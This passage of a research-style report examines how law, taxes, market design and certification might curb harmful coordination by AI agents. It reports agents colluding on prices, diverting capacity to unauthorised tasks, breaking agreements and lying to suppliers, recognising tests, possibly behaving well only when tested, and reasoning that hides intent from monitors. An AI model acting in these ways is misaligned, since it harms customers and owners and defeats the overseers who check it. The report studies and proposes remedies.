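California and New York have gone further. Since 1 January 2026, California has banned firms in every industry from using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy, and from coercing others to adopt the prices the algorithm recommends. National Law Review's *Algorithmic Pricing Risk* (2026) says the law also makes it much easier to bring a case. New York's law covers only rented homes, but it treats the shared software as the means of collusion, so there is less need to prove that landlords agreed with one another.

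Seattle has a ban too, and Shelterforce's *Legislators Push Back Against Rent Setting Software* (2025) reports a fine of $7,500 each time a landlord uses such a service to help price a unit. A landlord who could gain $600 a year by charging $50 more a month would lose money on average by using the software if the chance of being fined were above 8%.

These laws fit what Hadfield and Koh call "backdoor collusion", in which one company sells competing firms agents that are good at keeping prices high. They fit Lee's experiment less well, because the agents there kept prices high without communicating, sometimes while running on different models. California's law would probably not cover such sellers without proof of an agreement or coercion, and a ban on shared software would not cover those that use different models. A ban on all pricing software would cover them, but it would also stop a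 shop from using it to cut prices quickly when it had too much stock.

The European Union and Britain rely on older, general bans, which cover "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In 2016 the EU's top court ruled on travel agencies whose booking platform had messaged them about a cap on discounts. It held that a court could presume an agency had joined a concerted practice if the agency knew about the message and didn't object. That year Britain's competition regulator fined a poster seller that had used software to carry out an agreement with a rival on Amazon. Both cases involved some communication between firms or through a platform, so European and British law probably doesn't cover agents that independently learn to keep prices high either.

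### When rivals want to slow down

Competition law may miss harmful coordination by agents and still block useful agreements between their owners. A pact between the boards in Critch's story to keep their human check-ins would be an agreement between competitors to work more slowly. In 1978 an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, and the US Supreme Court rejected that defense. An agreement about safety checks that left prices alone would be easier to defend, but a cautious lawyer might still advise against it.

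Regulators have reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The agreement spared the carmakers expensive competition and left the public with dirtier air.

A government can avoid the problem by requiring the check-ins itself, since firms that all obey the same rule don't need an agreement. It can also say in advance which agreements it will allow. Britain's competition regulator did this for some environmental agreements in 2023, and could do it for agreements on human oversight of AI agents. But national rules wouldn't bind foreign rivals, so a country that imposed them alone might still lose business.

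### A charge on AI capacity

Pinter studies a blunter measure, a charge on every unit of AI capacity that firms install, which the government returns to households. When a firm in his model installs more capacity, its agents divert some of it, and the firm ignores how much this raises the risk of a shared loss. In one example, firms install 1 unit of capacity, while people would be best off with about 0.86.

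With two industries, the charge can backfire. Pinter imagines a software industry, where agents divert about 61% of capacity, and a device industry, where they divert 0.25%. Customers want the two products together, so when device makers expand, software becomes scarce and its price rises. Useful work in the software industry then pays better, and agents there divert less. A charge on devices reverses this, so software agents divert more.

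| Industry that pays a small charge | Change in total diversion per unit of charge | Change in people's welfare per unit of charge |
|---|---|---|
| Software | −0.279 | +0.029 |
| Devices | +0.024 | −0.007 |
| Both, at the same rate | −0.256 | +0.022 |

A government that didn't know which industry was which might do best to charge both. Pinter's model was run with 27 combinations of the weights that agents put on their unauthorised tasks, and a small common charge raised welfare in all of them. The gain was small, though. A charge of about 10% of the cost of installing capacity benefited people as much as a 0.047% rise in consumption, or roughly $24 a year for someone who spends $50,000. Firms whose agents divert nothing would also pay the full rate.

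In the same model, requiring all firms to check their agents more carefully raises wages, which brings back some of the diversion. Firms would already check slightly too much if there were no risk of a shared loss. With that risk, more checking could make people better or worse off overall.

Moving a little money from new capacity to checking works better. It reduces both diversion and the risk of a shared loss, and useful output stays about the same at first because better control makes up for the smaller stock of AI. A government might therefore do better to combine a capacity charge with support for checking than to demand more checks alone. Pinter chose the numbers for illustration. Setting real rates would require data, which nobody has yet collected, on how much capacity agents divert in each industry.

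## Designing markets and agents to protect the public

Liability discourages harm through the threat of damages that may come years later. Governments and marketplaces can also prevent some harmful deals by changing how agents meet and trade.

### A separate economy for agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe "sandbox economies", sets of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. People may plan a sandbox economy, or it may emerge as more people and firms use agents. It may also be sealed off from the human economy or open to it, depending on how far events in one affect the other. A supervised trial in which agents manage a city's delivery vans would be planned and fairly open. When Muse and Dots buy from ordinary shops, they take part in an unplanned and very open economy.

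Tomašev and colleagues expect agent markets to be unplanned and open unless someone intervenes, and one of their worries is speed. Automated trading probably helped cause the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices suddenly collapsed, and agents could spread such crashes to other markets. Giving agents their own currency might contain the damage, because people supervising its exchange for ordinary money might be able to stop a panic among agents before it reached anyone's savings.

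An agent economy completely sealed off from the human one would be useless, because nothing it produced could reach people. Even partial sealing requires shops to cooperate, because a shop that accepted only the agents' currency would lose sales to shops that took dollars. Sealing seems to protect better against crashes than against drift, and it might make drift harder to notice. The trouble in Critch's production web starts when automated firms trade mostly with one another, and a currency that only agents use could encourage that.

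### Equal budgets

A second proposal is meant to help people whose agents are weaker or poorer than other people's. It adapts an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Everyone's agent would get the same amount of a special currency to bid for shared resources, such as computing power or access to data.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal each get 100 tokens to spend on 10 hours of fast computing and 10 hours with a laboratory robot. Ana and Ben value an hour of computing as much as four hours with the robot, while Cal wants only the robot. Ana's and Ben's agents bid up the price of computing until their combined 200 tokens buy exactly the 10 hours.

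| | Buys | Price per hour | Would they rather have someone else's purchase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 hours of computing | 20 | No, Cal's robot time is worth only 2.5 hours of computing to her |
| Ben | 5 hours of computing | 20 | No, for the same reason |
| Cal | 10 hours with the robot | 10 | No, he has no use for computing |

The result passes what Dworkin called the envy test, because nobody would swap their share for another's. But if Ana registers an invented person and collects another 100 tokens, the price of computing rises to 30 tokens an hour, so she gets 6.7 hours and Ben gets 3.3. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring each account holder to prove they are a distinct human, such as with an iris scan or through people the system has already verified.

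Even with equal budgets, a better agent may bid more shrewdly or get more done in an hour, and people without agents get nothing unless someone bids for them. The auction also doesn't account for people outside it, so it does nothing for a town downstream if Ana uses her computing time to run a dirty factory. Tomašev and colleagues cite early studies of similar auctions and recommend small pilots before anyone tries this widely.

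### Markets with a public goal

Spillovers such as river pollution are easier to address with what the economist Mariana Mazzucato calls a mission, a public goal that markets are set up to serve. A public fund could pay agents for each measured drop in a river's pollution, and firms that used to ignore the river would then compete to clean it.

The agents would be competing to score well on the measurement, though. If moving the waste pipe below the sensor costs less than cleaning the waste, some agent will probably discover that. Critics of mission-led policy in the human economy also argue that it oversimplifies the goal, relies too much on central direction, draws on too narrow a range of views, favours chosen industries and causes harm elsewhere. Tomašev and colleagues accept that the approach has yet to produce results in many areas. They hope agents will be easier to coordinate than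 people, which may be true, but agents can't settle which goal to pursue. That requires a political decision like the three-way vote on pollution.

### Knowing whose agent it is

Liability and nearly all of these schemes depend on tracing an agent to its owner. The usual design gives each agent an identifier and a secret digital key, which the agent uses to sign transactions. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) explains that anyone can check the signature without contacting the agent or its owner.

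A lasting identifier also lets an agent build a record. A marketplace could issue a signed certificate confirming that a seller's agent had completed 500 sales, and the agent could show it to the next buyer. The buyer's agent can refuse to deal with an agent that has no certificate, much as Chassang's farms refused selfish partners. Tomašev and colleagues mention proposals to make it illegal to trade with unregistered agents.

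Payment companies have begun to build parts of this. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop, its bank and the buyer's bank see that an agent made a purchase, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026).

The main gap is institutional. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that technical standards for identifiers are mature, but no widely trusted body exists to issue the identifiers. It proposes an independent registry that would owe duties to a court or regulator and refuse any agent whose ownership was unclear. Delegation is also a problem, because an agent may pass a job to a second agent, which hires a third, and *AI Identity* (2026) finds that no technical standard covers the whole chain.

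Registration could also reduce people's privacy. If every agent reveals its owner, shops can more easily charge different people different prices. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a national identity system in China that hides the owner from the businesses an agent deals with and reveals the owner only to an authority with legal permission. Owners' privacy from the state therefore depends on how well the legal process limits disclosure. Cryptography can also keep smaller details private. For example, an agent could prove that it has enough money for a purchase without revealing its whole budget.

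Knowing the owner doesn't make an agent behave well. Everyone knew who owned DuPont's factory.

### Who is in a position to act

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote its August 2026 report for the Australian government. In it, Reid and O'Callaghan sort agent systems by how much common authority the agents are under, because that determines who can fix a problem.

- **One organisation runs every agent.** It can impose any control it likes. For instance, it can make agents exchange forms with fixed fields instead of free text, so that a booking agent stops and asks when the departure airport is missing.
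- **Several organisations share a set of rules, as in a marketplace.** Each controls its own agents, and the marketplace has to handle what happens between them. It can keep shared records, delay transactions or suspend trading.
- **Agents meet on the open internet.** Nobody is in charge. An organisation can limit what its agent is able to do, or join voluntary standards and deal with others that have joined.

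A firm can move from the first group to another without noticing. For example, it may build a customer-service agent for human customers, and then a customer sends an agent instead.

Reid and colleagues argue that when agents draw on a shared resource, such as a reservoir, a firm that voluntarily tells its agents to hold back soon loses out to firms that don't. Owners also have little reason to look for collusion, since they profit from it. The researchers therefore recommend that marketplaces require monitoring, watch for prices that rise together, and pause trading when they do.

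These options come from existing research, and Reid and colleagues don't claim to have measured how well each one works. Such evidence is generally lacking, but several groups have tested remedies for collusion.

### What reduces collusion between pricing agents

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, put two copies of the model DeepSeek-V3.1 in the simulated market that Fish and colleagues used. The agents' instructions stressed long-run profit and warned against anything that would undermine it. Garra tested three remedies, each in seven runs of 300 rounds. The price index here is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

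| Remedy | Average price | Collusion index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| A warning that someone is monitoring the market | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| A deduction from profits for overcharging | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| A third seller that sets prices at random | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The deduction grew with a seller's past overcharging and with the chance of detection. Garra didn't tell the agents the formula, and their written plans showed no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. Seeing lower profits when prices were high was enough to change their pricing.

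A real regulator would find this harder, because the formula needs the competitive price. A researcher can calculate that price in a simulation, but nobody knows exactly how demand responds to price in a real market. The third seller had the largest effect, pushing prices below the competitive level even after Garra recalculated that level for a market with a random seller. But using one would also require knowing the competitive price, because Garra centred the seller's random prices on the competitive price for two sellers. Someone would also have to run the business.

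The owner's instructions mattered more than the deduction did. When the owner mentioned that lower prices bring in more sales, the index was −0.17 with no remedy. These figures are rough because they come from one model, with only seven runs per condition.

Simply telling agents not to collude has had wildly different results:

- Riemer and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, tried it on a small DeepSeek model. The average price rose from 1.67 to 1.90 while profits fell, so buyers and sellers both did worse. GPT-5.4 responded better to the same kind of instruction.
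- Keppo and colleagues found that a similar instruction cut the price to 1.04, which is 29% below the competitive level and barely above the cost of 1.
- In the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, a written ban made collusion between two copies of GPT-5 Mini worse, raising its average severity from 2.9 to 3.6 on a scale that ends at 4.

A regulator therefore couldn't assume that an instruction which worked on one model would work on the next.

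Fines also have a mixed record. Riemer and colleagues had a copy of the same language model act as a warden and set fines, which came to a few percent of profits. The profit-based collusion index fell only from 0.44 to 0.39. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used fixed rules that took 35% of a round's profit for a first-level offence and up to 100% for later ones, and severe collusion became rare. If agents weigh penalties against what collusion earns, larger fines should deter them more, but the two experiments also used different markets and models, so the size of the fines may not fully explain the difference.

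Even with the heavy fines, strong or severe collusion occurred in 24% of runs, down from 71%. The fines also had to be used often, with at least one sanction in 81 of the 90 runs. The firms' total profits fell by 16%, partly because of the fines.

### Certifying agents before they set prices

Riemer and colleagues want agents to pass a behavioural test before they make decisions that affect markets. A firm using a pricing agent would have to show that it competes, or the law would presume an intention to collude.

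Their reason is that the usual evidence of intent may be missing. Prices can rise even when a firm's instructions forbid collusion, and the agent's written reasoning may not reveal intent either. The researchers found a pattern in the small DeepSeek model's internal activity that separated moments leading to collusion from moments leading to competition, and they strengthened or reversed it while the model ran. The profit-based index fell to 0.01 in one direction and rose to 0.78 in the other. Yet a second model that read the agents' reasoning estimated the chance of collusion at 32–34% in every case. Seven different models used as judges also failed to detect the change.

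This weakens one of the controls that Reid and colleagues list, monitoring agents' reasoning for signs of collusion. But the experiment involved deliberately changing the model's internals, so it shows that a model's reasoning can fail to match its behaviour, not how often this happens in ordinary use.

Riemer and colleagues haven't designed a full certificate, but they set out what one would need:

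- The tests stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers can't train for them.
- Testers score the prices and profits an agent achieves. To pass, it has to price near the competitive level, which rules out an agent that earns little because its prices are absurdly high.
- The agent faces many kinds of rival, including ones known to collude.
- The certificate covers one fixed set of instructions. Retraining the agent or adding to its instructions makes the certificate void.

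The last condition could be expensive, because a shop might need a new test whenever it reworded its instructions. But it is hard to avoid, given how much one sentence changed prices in Garra's markets and in those of Fish and colleagues. A certificate that covered a model in every use would be cheaper but less reliable.

An agent might also compete during the test and collude afterwards, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleanly only in the laboratory. This is plausible, since Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the vending-machine test. Riemer and colleagues suggest checking the model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test, because its written reasoning might not show them.

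A human manager may lawfully watch a rival's prices and follow them, so some people object that forbidding software from doing the same would be unfair. Riemer and colleagues reply that the law tolerates this in people because they find it hard to sustain, and that AI agents don't. Their argument is fairly convincing for markets with two or three sellers, where the experiments found the most collusion, but less so for markets with many sellers.

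*The Market Is the Reward* (2026) raises the more basic objection that good agents produce good markets only under suitable rules. In its simulation, the same agents gained or lost depending on the market's rule. The paper reports that the first live agent marketplaces combine tests of agents with rules on registration, how often agents may act, and what happens when a deal fails. This combination seems sensible, because a certificate for competitive pricing doesn't show how an agent will behave when it buys supplies or chooses a production process.

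### Rules that developers set for themselves

Developers can act without waiting for a regulator. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation, without representing that side's interests. This goes beyond loyalty to whoever is paying for the model.

Publishing a rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in July, and Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers in September. Following the rule might also cost a model's owner money. A lie by Opus 5.5 may have saved 35 cents a can. At that rate, a shop that sells 1,000 cans a month could lose up to $350 a month by switching to an equally capable agent that won't lie.

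Agents are rarely equally capable, though. GPT-6 Astra never lied in the vending test and still earned more than any model that did, so a developer with a better model can probably adopt stricter rules and still compete. Some owners may also prefer a scrupulous agent because they could be liable for what it does, or because they suspect that an agent willing to lie to suppliers would lie to them. There is little direct evidence on whether strict rules drive customers away.

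Whether an agent survives competition also depends on which rule it follows. In the two-firm example, a firm whose agent refuses the dirty process sells nothing and disappears. An agent that refuses to collude is more likely to survive. If one petrol station's agent insists on competing, its owner and the rival across the road each earn 100 a day instead of 180. The owner is poorer but hasn't fallen behind the rival, so selection doesn't remove the agent, although the owner may.

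A developer's rule can also apply to many competitors at once. If every firm in a market uses the same developer's agents, following the rule puts none of them at a disadvantage. Once another developer offers an agent without the rule, a law or marketplace has to impose it.

### What works when one firm acts alone

Some measures are worth adopting whatever everyone else does. Others do little until nearly everybody joins.

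| Measure | If one firm or marketplace adopts it alone |
|---|---|
| Human approval for large purchases | It protects the firm from its own agent's mistakes |
| An equal-budget auction | It works for whatever resources the organiser controls |
| A pricing agent that won't collude | Customers gain, but the owner gives up profit |
| Limits on using a shared resource | Rivals take what the firm leaves |
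| A separate currency for agents | Trade moves to markets that accept ordinary money |
| Refusing unregistered agents | It depends on how many honest agents have registered |

Steering only some of the agents in a market towards competition can still help against collusion. When Riemer and colleagues did this, prices improved, though by less than when they steered all of the agents.

Registration may become self-sustaining once enough honest agents have registered. Suppose 1,000 agents visit a shop each day. The 980 honest ones bring in a profit of 5 each, while the 20 dishonest ones never register and cost the shop 100 each. If no agents have registered, a shop that turns away unregistered agents saves 2,000 but loses 4,900, so it lets them all in. Once more than 580 honest agents have registered, turning away unregistered agents saves the shop more than it loses. Shops then start refusing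 them, which gives the remaining honest owners a reason to register their agents. A government or a large payment network might only have to push registration past that point.

Limits on a shared resource have no such tipping point. The more firms hold back, the more is left for any firm that doesn't, so someone has to enforce the limits no matter how many firms have agreed to them.
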